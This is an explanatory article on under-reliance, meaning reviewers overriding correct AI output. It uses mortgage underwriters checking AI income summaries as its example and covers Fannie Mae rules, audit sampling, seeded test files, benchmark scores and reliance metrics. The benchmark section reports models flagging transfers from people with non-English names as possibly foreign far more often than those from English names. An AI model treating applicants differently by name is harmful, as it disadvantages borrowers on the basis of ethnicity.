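# Under-reliance on correct AI assistance: measuring and reducing wrong overrides in human review

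## What under-reliance is, and how an income summary is reviewed

Under-reliance is rejecting, changing or needlessly redoing AI output that was correct. It can occur wherever software drafts an answer and a member of staff makes the final decision, as when a radiologist reads a scan that a program has already marked, or a bank employee checks a figure that a language model has taken from a customer's documents. The opposite failure, over-reliance, is accepting output that was wrong; psychologists call the tendency behind it automation bias. Organisations tend to watch for over-reliance because they set up human review mainly to catch the AI's mistakes. Under-reliance can introduce mistakes into correct work, and it wastes time even when it does no other harm.

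Mortgage lending is a convenient example because much of the work is arithmetic with a definite answer. An AI system reads a borrower's pay slips, tax forms and bank statements and writes an income summary, a statement of what the borrower earns. An underwriter, the lender's employee who decides whether the application meets the rules for a loan, then reviews the summary. The underwriter can keep the AI's figure or override it by replacing it with another. Since the AI's figure is either right or wrong, the review can end in four ways.

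| | Underwriter keeps the figure | Underwriter overrides the figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | The correct figure stands | Under-reliance: a wrong override, if the new figure is incorrect |
| AI was wrong | Over-reliance: the error stands | A catch, if the new figure is correct |

An override can replace one error with another, as when an underwriter notices that the AI left out a bonus but then adds the wrong amount. Overriding a correct figure does not always introduce an error, since lending rules sometimes allow more than one answer.

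The table also misses unneeded rework, because it records only final decisions. Suppose an underwriter sets a correct summary aside, spends twenty minutes rebuilding the figure from the documents and arrives at the same number. The file shows an acceptance. The rework adds no error, but the lender has paid for the same calculation twice. It can be called unneeded only in hindsight, because nobody knows that a summary is correct before checking it, and a quick look at the pay slip is the reviewer's job.

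These definitions are close to those in the research literature. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe under-reliance as rejecting correct AI advice and over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. Under the definition they adopt, reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Reviewers who accept or override everything don't meet this definition. But a manager who measures only one of the failures will reward the other, because reviewers can avoid under-reliance by accepting all advice, or over-reliance by overriding all of it.

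### Trust, reliance and "disuse"

Reliance is behaviour, so an observer can record whether the underwriter kept the figure or changed it. Trust is an attitude, a belief that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain. Each can occur without the other. An underwriter who distrusts the software may still accept its figures because forty files are waiting, and a colleague who thinks highly of it may recalculate every summary because the lender's procedure requires it. A staff survey about trust therefore cannot replace a count of decisions. Raees and Papangelis cite recent experiments in which researchers could not tell from measurements of trust whether people relied on AI appropriately.

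An underwriter can also agree with the AI without relying on it. One who keeps the AI's figure of $5,200 a month may have reached the same figure unaided. Researchers usually address this with a sequential task, in which people typically give their own answer before they see the advice and can then change it. Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used a sequential design. A lender that shows the summary at the outset never collects that first answer, so it cannot tell how many of its acceptances were reliance. Wrong overrides are easier to interpret, because an underwriter who had the correct figure on the screen and entered a different one did not rely on it.

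A larger reason for caution in applying laboratory results to a lender is that 20 of the same 22 studies tested novices, and only two tested people with experience of the subject or of AI. An underwriter knows the rules, has made the calculation hundreds of times and is accountable for the loan. Those differences could plausibly raise or lower the rate of wrong overrides.

The idea is older than current AI. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley drew on aviation and other work with automated machinery in their 1997 paper *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse*. They called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". They saw false alarms as a common cause of disuse, because operators who have heard too many ignore the warning or switch it off. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's avoidance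 of an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it forecast better than a person.

Under-reliance is defined by what the AI's output was and what the reviewer did with it, regardless of the reviewer's motive. It differs from both disuse and algorithm aversion. Disuse covers abandoning a whole system, including one that deserves to be abandoned. Algorithm aversion is a psychological explanation, and a wrong override may have a different one. For example, an underwriter who likes the software may misread a pay slip and replace a correct figure with a wrong one.

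### What the underwriter checks

In the United States, mortgage rules depend heavily on who will buy the loan from the lender. Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys home loans on a very large scale, publishes its conditions, so a lender that plans to sell to it applies them from the start. Fannie Mae's *B3-3.1-01, General Income Information* (2026) requires the lender to document that income is stable, that the borrower has a history of receiving it and that it will probably continue. Qualifying income is the monthly amount that the rules allow the lender to count towards the loan, which can be less than the borrower's total income.

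Desktop Underwriter, Fannie Mae's automated underwriting software, lists the minimum documents for a loan, but the lender must judge whether a borrower's case needs more. If the documents do not establish that the income is stable, the lender must remove that income and resubmit the loan. An underwriter who asks for another document is therefore not necessarily under-relying on the AI, even if the summary turns out to be right.

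For an employee on base pay, the main documents are the latest pay slip and the latest W-2, the yearly statement of wages and tax that a US employer issues. The lender also confirms the job with the employer. Lenders used to need two years of W-2s, but according to Fannie Mae's *Income Assessment Simplified*, the shorter list took effect on 1 June 2026. Such changes are a likely source of under-reliance, because an underwriter who learned the old rule may send back a summary based on one W-2 as incomplete even though it meets the current rule. Fannie Mae's *Selling Policy Communications*, a running list of changes, also includes an October 2026 update to the requirements on whether income will continue and how lenders confirm employment.

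The calculation begins with a classification. In Fannie Mae's *B3-3.3-01, Base Income* (2026), fixed base income means a set salary, or a fixed hourly rate with guaranteed minimum hours. Variable base income means an hourly rate with fluctuating hours, or a rate that itself varies. For fixed income the lender converts the gross pay for one period into a monthly amount. A table in an earlier edition of Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* gives the conversions:

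- annual pay: divide by 12
- twice-monthly pay: multiply by 2
- two-weekly pay: multiply by 26, then divide by 12
- weekly pay: multiply by 52, then divide by 12

The 2026 rewrite moved this material to a new page. For fixed base income, the only policy change Fannie Mae lists is the shorter set of documents. The current rule also requires the calculated qualifying income to be consistent with the borrower's base earnings so far this year or, if those cover less than 30 days, with the previous year's earnings.

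Variable income needs at least twelve months of history, and Fannie Mae permits two ways to calculate it. The lender can average the income, in a way that depends on its trend, or multiply average monthly hours by the current hourly rate. A borrower might work 150 hours a month for a year, at $24 an hour for the first six months and $26 for the last six. A plain average of the year's income is $3,750 a month, while average hours at the current rate give $3,900. If the AI uses one method and the underwriter prefers the other, the underwriter may replace one acceptable figure with another, which takes time but is not a wrong override.

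A useful income summary sets out these steps so that a reviewer can follow them. It names the employer, classifies the income, states the pay frequency and gross pay per period, and shows the formula with its monthly result. It also compares that result with year-to-date earnings, cites the document behind each figure, and notes any conflicts. Lenders choose the format. The April text of Fannie Mae's letter to lenders, *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), requires them to have written AI policies, assign an owner to review those policies at least once a year, and disclose how they use AI if Fannie Mae asks. It contains no rule on when a reviewer should override the AI.

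According to National Mortgage Professional's *TRUE Releases AI Governance Guide Ahead Of Fannie Mae Deadline*, the mortgage-software vendor TRUE argues that lenders using language models need to keep evidence of where a figure came from, how they validated it independently and whether a user changed it. TRUE has an obvious interest in saying so, but a lender that stores only the final figure cannot tell which figures were overridden, so it cannot identify the wrong overrides.

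### One file, worked through

In this invented file, a borrower applies in early July 2026 for a loan to buy a one-unit home to live in. The borrower earns a fixed salary of $2,400 before tax every two weeks. The latest pay slip covers 8 to 21 June, has a pay date of 26 June and shows year-to-date earnings of $31,200. Monthly debts come to $2,300: $1,750 for the new housing payment, $380 for a car loan with three years left and $170 for credit cards.

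The AI multiplies $2,400 by 26, divides by 12 and reports $5,200 a month. The underwriter sees two salary deposits on the June bank statement and concludes that the salary is paid twice a month. The underwriter therefore replaces the AI's figure with $4,800.

The mistake is easy to make because a two-weekly schedule puts two paydays in most months and three in the others, so a single month's statement can look exactly like twice-monthly pay. Over a year, a two-weekly schedule has 26 payments, two more than a twice-monthly one. Those two payments of $2,400, spread over twelve months, account for the missing $400 a month. The pay slip would have shown that the pay was two-weekly. It covers fourteen days, and the $31,200 total is thirteen payments, half of a year's 26. An employer paying on the 15th and the last day of each month would have made only eleven payments by 26 June, for a total of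 $26,400.

The debt-to-income ratio, monthly debts divided by monthly qualifying income, carries the error into the loan decision.

| | AI's summary | Underwriter's override |
|---|---|---|
| Pay frequency | Every two weeks | Twice a month |
| Calculation | $2,400 × 26 / 12 | $2,400 × 2 |
| Qualifying income | $5,200 | $4,800 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 44.2% | 47.9% |
| Against a 45% limit | Within | Over |
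| Against a 50% limit | Within | Within |

The debt-to-income limit depends on how the lender underwrites the loan. Under Fannie Mae's *B3-6-02, Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2025), the maximum for manual underwriting is 36%, or up to 45% for borrowers who meet extra requirements on credit score and reserves (savings left over after the purchase). The maximum for loans underwritten through Desktop Underwriter is 50%. That cap was still in place in June 2026, when Hollier (2026), in *Fannie’s DU More Restrictive Than Freddie*, reported that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis believe it restricts the availability of credit.

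So the override puts the borrower over the limit only if the lender underwrites this loan manually. Suppose it does, and that the borrower has a credit score of 730 and is borrowing 80% of the home's value. For a loan of that size, Fannie Mae's *Eligibility Matrix* (2026) allows a ratio of up to 45% with a score of 720 and no reserves, or with a score of 700 and six months' reserves. This borrower therefore qualifies on the AI's correct figure but not on the underwriter's. To get back under 45% of $4,800, the borrower would needlessly have to cut monthly debt payments by $140. Fannie Mae will apply a revised matrix to manually underwritten loans it buys from 22 February 2027, and its summary of the revision mentions changes to credit scores and reserves but not to the ratio limits.

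The same loan, at 47.9%, would stay under the cap in Desktop Underwriter. Even there, Fannie Mae requires minimum reserves for cash-out refinances, loans in which an owner borrows against the home for cash, when the ratio exceeds 45%.

Most borrowers are not this close to a limit. With the same pay, the mistake pushes the ratio over the 45% limit only when monthly debts are between $2,160 and $2,340. If the debts were $1,500, the ratio would rise from about 29% to about 31%, still below even the 36% limit, and the loan would be approved. The override would still be wrong because it would leave an incorrect income figure in the file, but a lender that looked only at approvals and refusals would never notice it.

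The AI can also confuse the two pay schedules. If the employer had paid $2,400 twice a month and the AI had treated the pay as two-weekly, the summary would have shown $5,200 a month instead of the correct $4,800. An underwriter who changed it to $4,800 would have made a catch, though the same edit was a wrong override in the first file. An underwriter who left it unchanged would have passed the loan at a ratio of 44.2% when the real ratio was 47.9%.

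## Establishing whether the AI's summary was right

The lender's record of the change from $5,200 to $4,800 would look the same in both files. To count wrong overrides, a lender must first work out the right answer for each file from evidence other than the AI's figure and the underwriter's.

### What counts as a right answer

A summary can be wrong because the AI misread a document, miscalculated, misapplied a rule or made a poor judgement about the future. Some of these tasks can have more than one right answer.

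| Level | Example | Right answers | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the document | Gross pay of $2,400 for 8 to 21 June | One | None |
| Arithmetic | $2,400 × 26 / 12 = $5,200 | One, given the inputs | Rounding, up to a few dollars a month |
| Applying the lender's rule | Choosing how to average variable pay | One or several | Any figure that a permitted method produces |
| Judgement | Whether overtime will continue | Often several | Any conclusion that the file supports |

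The AI's readings should match the page exactly. If a scan is too blurred to read, the correct output is a note that it is illegible. An underwriter who then asks for a better copy has not overridden the AI.

Arithmetic needs a small allowance for rounding. For a borrower guaranteed 40 hours a week at $23.17, monthly income comes to $4,016 if the lender multiplies weekly pay by 52 and divides by 12, but $4,013 if someone multiplies it by 4.33. A tolerance of $5 would cover the difference and be far too small to hide a mistake about pay frequency. The lender should set the tolerance before the audit starts.

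A lender might prefer to ignore any error too small to affect the loan. In examples from Fannie Mae's *Accuracy of DU Data, DU Tolerances, and Errors in the Credit Report* (2019), a lender must resubmit a loan to Desktop Underwriter if the debt-to-income ratio rises from 44% to 46%, but not if it rises from 46% to 48%. But for a borrower with monthly debts of $2,392, the rise from 46% to 48% means income has fallen from $5,200 to about $4,983. An auditor who used resubmission as the test would record a figure that was off by $217 as correct. It is better to record separately whether a figure was wrong and whether the error mattered.

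The auditor needs the version of the rules that applied to the loan. Fannie Mae published changes to its rental-income rules on 2 September 2026 and let lenders adopt them immediately or wait until 1 December, so for three months the same file could have had two correct figures. Variable pay poses the same problem permanently, because lenders may choose between two methods. For the hourly worker described earlier, the answer key should list both $3,750 and $3,900. A lender that wants a single figure can adopt one method as house policy, but it must then build that policy into the AI system and train underwriters in it.

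Some questions that seem to need judgement have set rules. Under Fannie Mae's *General Income Information* (2026), a lender may conclude that income with no end date will continue if the file documents the required history and nothing suggests otherwise. If the income has an end date, the lender must document that it will last at least three years from the date of the loan note. A borrower moving to lower pay must qualify on the lower amount.

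The rules leave other questions open. Fannie Mae's *Standards for Employment-Related Income* (2026) lets unspecified "positive factors" make up for a work history of less than two years. According to Pennymac's *Fannie Mae Income Assessment Policy Updates*, a loan buyer's summary of the 2026 rules, the lender must analyse the trend in overtime income. Suppose a borrower's overtime averaged $600 a month for over a year but dipped in the last two months, and the AI counts some of it while the underwriter counts none. If the file supports either conclusion, the auditor should record that, exclude the file from the wrong-override rate, and report the number of such files alongside the rate. The borrower's later overtime does not settle what was reasonable to expect at the time, and whether the borrower later defaulted is even weaker evidence.

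### Recalculation and adjudication

An auditor first recalculates qualifying income independently, using the borrower's documents and the rules that applied, and records the figure, the method and any judgements made. The auditor should see neither the AI's summary nor the underwriter's figure, because someone who has already seen $5,200 is likely to check that number instead of starting from the pay slip. Fannie Mae's *Beyond the Guide* advises lenders to keep the people who evaluate loan quality independent of the production team. That stops underwriters from auditing their own work, but an independent auditor can still see both figures in the file, so somebody has to remove them first.

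Treating the underwriter's final figure as the answer key would make every override correct by definition, although it would save work. Existing loan files can also be an unreliable answer key. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a test at Erste Bank in Austria in which an AI system checked 11 corporate loan applications against 36 of the bank's lending rules. The bank already knew of 13 policy exceptions (departures from policy that staff must document) in these applications, and the AI correctly marked 11 of them. It also found genuine exceptions that the earlier human review had overlooked, such as missing collateral. Scoring the AI against the existing files would have counted these as false alarms. The AI also raised real false alarms, but Voboril and an expert examined only selected findings, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

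After the recalculation, the lender compares the figures from the AI, the underwriter and the auditor. If they agree within the tolerance, the summary can count as correct. If they disagree, a senior underwriter should go back to the documents and decide, seeing the competing figures and workings but not who produced them. The auditor's figure should not be accepted automatically. If auditors made mistakes in 2% of files, they would report about 20 AI errors in every 1,000 correct summaries, and underwriters who had rightly accepted those summaries would appear to have over-relied on the AI.

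### Which files to audit, and how many

The wrong-override rate, u, is the number of correct summaries that underwriters replaced with wrong answers, divided by the number of correct summaries. Auditing only the overrides gives the numerator but not the denominator, because underwriters accepted most of the correct summaries.

Suppose underwriters review 10,000 summaries, accept 9,400 and override 600. An audit of the overrides finds that 270 replaced a right figure with a wrong one, 300 corrected an error and 30 replaced one error with another. So 45% of the overrides were wrong, but u, the share of correct summaries that were overridden, also depends on how many accepted summaries were correct. If 2% of the accepted summaries contain errors, the AI produced 9,482 correct summaries and u is 2.8%. If 20% contain errors, it produced 7,790 and u is 3.5%. The catch rate, c, changes far more,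 from 58% to 14%. A lender that audits only overrides could therefore have a very weak review process without knowing it.

The remedy is to draw separate random samples of overrides and acceptances and weight the results. If the lender audits 300 overrides and 900 acceptances, each audited override represents two files and each audited acceptance represents more than ten. If 2% of acceptances contain errors, pooling the 1,200 files without weights would give an error rate of about 13%, nearly five times the true rate.

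Lenders that sell to Fannie Mae can build on an audit they already run. Fannie Mae's *Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026) requires them to select loans for review at least monthly, using a random sample and a targeted sample that supplements but cannot replace it. However, these audits cover only loans that the lender made or bought. If a wrong override leads to a refusal, as it could in the manually underwritten file above, there is no loan to sample. An audit of overrides therefore has to sample from all the summaries that underwriters reviewed, including those for applicants who were refused or withdrew.

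For a simple random sample, the standard formula for the number of correct summaries needed is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected rate, d is the margin of error and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. Estimating a 3% rate to within one percentage point requires 1.96² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.01², or about 1,100, correct summaries. Only about 34 of these would be wrongly overridden. Nobody knows in advance which summaries are correct, so the lender would have to audit about 1,180 files if the AI is right 95% of the time, and about 1,400 if it is right 80% of the time.

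Fannie Mae sets a looser minimum of 95% confidence and 2% precision for lenders that choose statistical sampling. Estimating a 3% rate to within two points would take only about 280 correct summaries, but the estimate could easily fall between 1% and 5%.

Sampling overrides and accepted files separately makes better use of the auditors' time. In the example above, all the wrong overrides are among the 600 overrides, so auditing half of those would be enough to estimate u to within about a quarter of a point. Auditors need the accepted files mainly to find the AI errors that underwriters missed.

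Rates for individual underwriters are much harder to get. An underwriter who sees 100 correct summaries a month would take eleven months to reach 1,100, even if the lender audited every file. The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, and they won't be if one underwriter keeps misreading the same kind of pay slip.

### Seeded files

A lender can also slip test files with known answers into the queue. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, propose "sentinel" tasks, in which the employer deliberately supplies wrong AI output and pays a bonus to workers who correct it. If pay depends only on accuracy, checking affects pay only when the AI is wrong, so the employer must pay more to keep people checking as the AI becomes more accurate. The paper proves that the minimum payment grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate, if pay rises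 in direct proportion to accuracy and workers are indifferent to risk. Cutting errors from 10% to 1% raises that minimum tenfold. With sentinels, the incentive depends instead on how many the employer plants and how large the bonus is.

Their model leaves out under-reliance because it assumes that workers either correct an AI error or let it through, and never change a correct answer to a wrong one. A lender that planted only wrong summaries and rewarded underwriters for changing them might encourage wrong overrides. The seeded files should therefore include correct summaries, some of which look wrong at first sight, such as where a two-weekly salary appears alongside a bank statement showing two deposits.

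Seeding summaries known to be correct reveals wrong overrides without a further audit, but the result applies only to similar files. A small set also leaves the wrong-override rate uncertain. Even if underwriters left all 100 such summaries unchanged, the true rate on similar files could be as high as about 3%. The lender should build these files from invented or closed applications so that no real borrower's loan depends on a deliberately wrong figure.

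### What MortarBench adds

Public evidence on how often AI is right about mortgage documents is limited. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a test released in June, is built from questions that loan officers had put to a working AI assistant. The researchers kept 47 questions and wrote four cases for each, making 188. They took summary statistics from 300 real bank statements, generated synthetic 60-day statements to match, and added a standard loan-application profile for each applicant. Then they edited the documents so that each question had a known answer. To test a question about "buy now, pay later" payments, for example, they added or removed transactions until the statement contained exactly three. This method is much like seeding, except that it tests the AI rather than the reviewer.

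In the table, exact match means the whole answer was right, so an answer with one extra item in a list counts as a failure. The last column shows scores after the researchers used the models' own confidence ratings to filter lists of transactions.

| Model | Exact match | With confidence scores |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.0% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.8% | 77.5% |
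| Kimi K2.6 | 60.5% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.4% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 46.5% | 56.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 32.3% | 38.3% |

When asked to list transactions, the models included too many far more often than too few. In 36.7% of these questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro included at least one transaction that did not belong, and it never left one out. To reduce the excess, Toles and colleagues had each model rate its confidence in every transaction from 1 to 5, and discarded any rated below 5. Six of the seven models improved, but DeepSeek got worse. A lender could also use such ratings to decide which files people should review.

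The researchers examined 36 of Gemini's wrong answers on these lists. In 12 cases the model misclassified a transaction, such as by treating a personal loan as "buy now, pay later". In 10 it failed to match values properly, and in 8 it lacked knowledge of the field, as when it assumed that all wire transfers are international. An auditor who only checked that each amount appeared on the statement would have missed many of these errors. Giving the models access to Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* did not help, and sometimes lowered accuracy.

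The errors also tended to repeat. Toles and colleagues made two sets of documents for each question and answer. If Gemini was wrong on the first set, it was wrong on the second 76.0% of the time, compared with 7.1% if it had been right on the first. The pattern was weaker in the other models. Running the same model again is therefore a poor substitute for an independent recalculation. Auditors should also record the type of income in each file, since one repeated error could affect a whole group of borrowers. The models' answers also varied with the sender's name. When asked which deposits might have come from abroad, they picked out 74.0% of transfers from people with non-English names and 15.7% of those from people with English names.

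None of these scores is an error rate for income summaries. MortarBench consists of single questions about synthetic bank statements and application data, not write-ups of a borrower's income from pay slips and W-2s. Its format may also have lowered some models' scores. The instructions barred models from thinking out loud, and three models scored below 50%, worse than guessing, on yes-or-no questions with evenly split answers. Scores for general-purpose models also may not carry over to mortgage software built on them. The *TidalWave Benchmark Technical Report* (2026), from TidalWave and Columbia University, covers a 90-question forerunner of MortarBench. On a measure that gives partial credit, TidalWave's own assistant scored 84.2, and the Claude 4.5 model it is built on scored 71.4.

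The MortarBench project page, which presents Toles and colleagues' main results, gives no scores for newer models. Vals AI's *MortgageTax* benchmark has some for a related task, reading property tax certificates. Claude Opus 5 led in September 2026 with 72.06%, less than three points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores have levelled off. They may have levelled off at such a low level because some certificates are ambiguous or some of the supplied answers are wrong. A lender's answer key can also contain wrong answers.

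### Accurate summaries of forged documents

If a borrower submits a forged pay slip, the AI can read it correctly, apply the right rule and still report income the borrower does not have. An auditor who recalculated from the same pay slip would confirm the false figure.

People are not necessarily good at spotting such documents. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, started with 47 genuine financial documents issued to one person. They used AI agents to change the names, addresses and identifying numbers, but not the amounts or dates, producing 134 forged files for three fictitious applicants. Three people with experience of underwriting or loan processing each reviewed one applicant's files without knowing they were forged.

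Only 14 of the reviewers' 132 judgements (10.6%) raised a concern that traced back to a real edit. All 14 concerned mismatched account or taxpayer numbers, which the editing software had introduced and the researchers had knowingly left in. Reviewers noticed the mismatch in 9 of 23 cases where numbers conflicted within a single file, and in 5 of 78 where they conflicted only with another file. They raised no supported concern about the 31 files without a mismatch. Nobody identified an edit from its appearance, and the odd-looking backgrounds that reviewers mentioned were also in the genuine statements.

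With three reviewers, each looking at a different applicant, the 10.6% is weak evidence about underwriters in general. The study included no genuine files, so it cannot show how often reviewers would wrongly suspect an honest borrower. The researchers also work for a company that develops fraud-detection products. They did not change the amounts, so the study did not test whether reviewers would notice an inflated salary that did not match the year-to-date total.

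In these cases, the audit should separately record whether the summary matched the documents and whether it was right about the borrower. Suppose an underwriter phones the employer, learns that the applicant has never worked there and removes the income. That override is justified even though the AI summarized the documents correctly, so the lender should not count it as wrong.

The underwriter's reasons are also worth recording. In the study by Ren and colleagues, three of the suspicions were about features of the genuine documents, including a large transfer from a maturing savings certificate and an account with a zero balance. An underwriter who rejected a correct summary of an honest borrower's documents for reasons like these would be under-relying on the AI.

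To find forgeries, the auditor has to check sources outside the file. Fannie Mae's *Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Reverifications* (2025) requires lenders to request fresh verification of the information they used to qualify a borrower, which may include income and employment. If the employer's reply contradicts the pay slip, the auditor should find out why before settling on a figure. If no reply comes, the auditor can confirm only that the summary matches the documents, and should say so in the record.

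## Counting wrong overrides and their effect on accuracy

Once an audit has found the right figure for each file, the lender can count the wrong overrides and work out whether review made the files more or less accurate. The raw override rate, which is overrides divided by summaries reviewed, is the easiest number to get. Researchers more often report the agreement fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines as the share of decisions that match the system's. If a reviewer can only keep the AI's figure or replace it, the two numbers add up to 100%.

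Neither measure depends on who was right. Suppose the AI is right on 950 of 1,000 summaries and underwriters override 50. The override rate then equals the AI's error rate, which looks reassuring. If the underwriters override the 50 wrong summaries and correct every one, all 1,000 end up right. If they instead replace 50 correct summaries with wrong ones, the AI's 50 errors remain and accuracy falls to 90%.

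### When the underwriter answers first

Some measures need a sequential task. Suppose a lender runs one on 1,000 files, so that underwriters calculate the income themselves before they see the AI's summary and enter a final figure. An audit later gives these invented results:

| First answers | Files | Final figure right | Final figure wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 830 | 830 | 0 |
| Underwriter wrong, AI right | 120 | 84 | 36 |
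| Underwriter right, AI wrong | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Both wrong, with the same figure | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the reviewer changed to the AI's answer. Here the underwriters disagreed with the AI on 150 files and switched on 90, so the fraction is 60%. It counts the 84 switches that corrected a mistake the same way as the 6 that introduced one.

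For numerical answers, researchers can also measure how far the reviewer moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |AI's answer − first answer|

Raees and Papangelis invert the weight-of-advice fraction in their appendix. An underwriter who starts at $4,800, sees the AI's $5,200 and settles on $5,000 has moved half the way to the AI's figure, so the weight is 0.5. If the applicant is paid $2,400 every two weeks, $5,200 is the correct monthly income and the underwriter's $5,000 is wrong, although splitting the difference can be sensible with a forecast. The weight would also be 0.5 if the AI's $5,200 were wrong. It is undefined when the first answer matches the AI's.

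Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that do depend on who was right. Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the reviewer was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of those cases in which the reviewer switched to the right answer:

relative AI reliance = 84 / 120 = 70%

In the other 30% the underwriter stuck with a wrong figure despite correct advice, which Schemmer and colleagues call under-reliance. Relative self-reliance is the mirror measure. Of the cases where the reviewer was right at first and the AI was wrong, it is the share in which the reviewer kept the right answer:

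relative self-reliance = 24 / 30 = 80%

The pair leaves out every file on which the underwriter and the AI agreed at first, since agreement alone does not show reliance. Schemmer and colleagues also argue that it is collaboration rather than reliance when both were wrong and the reviewer then found the right answer. Leaving these files out makes sense for studying behaviour, but the 20 files on which both made the same mistake are still errors for the lender.

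The excluded files also make it easy to misread a rate. The 36 wrong overrides in this trial are 30% of the files where the underwriter was wrong at first and the AI was right. They are 24% of all initial disagreements, the denominator in Raees and Papangelis's formula for under-reliance, and 3.8% of all 950 correct summaries, the denominator in the wrong-override rate, u. Someone comparing a lender's 3.8% with a published 30% could conclude that its underwriters were far better than the people in the study, even if both groups had behaved identically.

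High scores on both measures don't guarantee that review was worthwhile either. The AI's advice raised the number of files the underwriters got right from 860 to 938, but the lender would have had 950 correct files if it had accepted every summary.

The review by Raees and Papangelis shows how little studies agree on what to report. Of its 22 studies, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance and only 8 under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. The review also groups the studies by their view of reliance. Ten score each final decision against the AI's correctness, ten follow Schemmer and colleagues, and two take a "dominance" view, based on whether the AI's influence on the person helped or harmed. The dominance view includes a category for reviewers who at first agree with correct advice and then change to a wrong answer. Relative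 AI reliance and relative self-reliance cannot capture this kind of wrong override.

### What the pair shows in experiments

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people recruited through a website for paid research. Each person judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake and could revise each answer after seeing the AI's. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on only half of them. Among participants who saw the AI's answers without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%.

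Participants switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 29.6% of the time, and from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 28.1% of the time. The researchers took the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the two similarly low rates suggest a general reluctance to switch, whether or not the AI was right.

That reluctance did them little harm, because on their own they were right 55.5% of the time, while the AI was right only 50% of the time. With its advice, they were right 53.9% of the time. Some researchers would count this as complementarity because people with advice did better than the AI alone, but Schemmer and colleagues require a result better than either achieves alone.

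The type of mistake an AI makes can matter as much as how many it makes. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people in the UK to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue, before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. The researchers trained one model on equal numbers of cases of each disease and another on data that was about 90% dengue, a problem known as class imbalance. Each participant saw 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses from each model, so the observed accuracy of both was 50%.

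| | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the full test set | 81.9% | 73.2% |
| Accuracy on the cases shown | 50% | 50% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.58 | 0.75 |

With the unbalanced model, participants who first chose the wrong disease switched to the right one in only 12% of cases where the AI was correct. Self-reliance rose by much less than this rate fell. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the model's bias and stopped following its advice even when it was right.

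The participants had some reason to reject the unbalanced model's repeated dengue diagnoses, because the researchers had told them that dengue was very rare in Europe, with six locally acquired cases. Rejecting those diagnoses would be sensible in an ordinary European clinic, but the experiment counted it as under-reliance whenever the fictitious patient did have dengue. The size of the effect is therefore weak evidence about underwriters, though the same mechanism could apply to them. If an AI often mishandles hourly pay, underwriters may start rejecting its correct summaries for hourly workers too. A single rate for all borrowers could hide this, so a lender should calculate u separately for each type of income.

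The experiment also exposed a weakness in measures that use a first answer. As participants worked through the unbalanced model's cases, they picked up some of its bias and became more likely to choose dengue even before they saw its advice on each patient. Similarly, an underwriter who has read AI summaries every day for a year may give a different first answer from someone who has worked without the AI.

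### When the underwriter sees the summary from the start

Most lenders would not want underwriters to calculate every income twice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, analyse the more common arrangement, in which the reviewer sees the case and the AI's answer together. The final decision is right if the reviewer accepts a correct answer or correctly overrides a wrong one:

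final accuracy = correct acceptances + correct overrides

Suppose underwriters review 1,000 summaries, of which 950 are correct. Their wrong-override rate, u, is 10%, and their catch rate, c, is 60%.

| | 950 correct summaries | 50 wrong summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriter keeps the figure | 855 files right | 20 files wrong |
| Underwriter overrides the figure | 95 files wrong | 30 files right |

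The underwriters correct 30 files that the AI got wrong and wrongly override 95 that it got right. That leaves 885 correct, so review has lowered accuracy from 95% to 88.5%. A manager who heard only that underwriters catch 60% of the AI's errors would probably think review was helping, because that figure leaves out the wrong overrides.

The calculation works for any AI accuracy, which the formulas call a:

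final accuracy = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)c

Review raises accuracy only if this is greater than a. Subtracting a from both sides leaves (1 − a)c − au > 0, which means that repairs must outnumber wrong overrides. Rearranged, the condition is:

u / c < (1 − a) / a

At 95% accuracy the right-hand side is 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%. At 99% it is 1.0%. As the AI gets more accurate, there are fewer errors to fix and more correct summaries to wrongly override, so underwriters can make fewer wrong overrides before their review lowers accuracy.

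| AI accuracy | Limit on u/c | Highest u if c is 60% | Highest u if c is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 11.1% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 5.3% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

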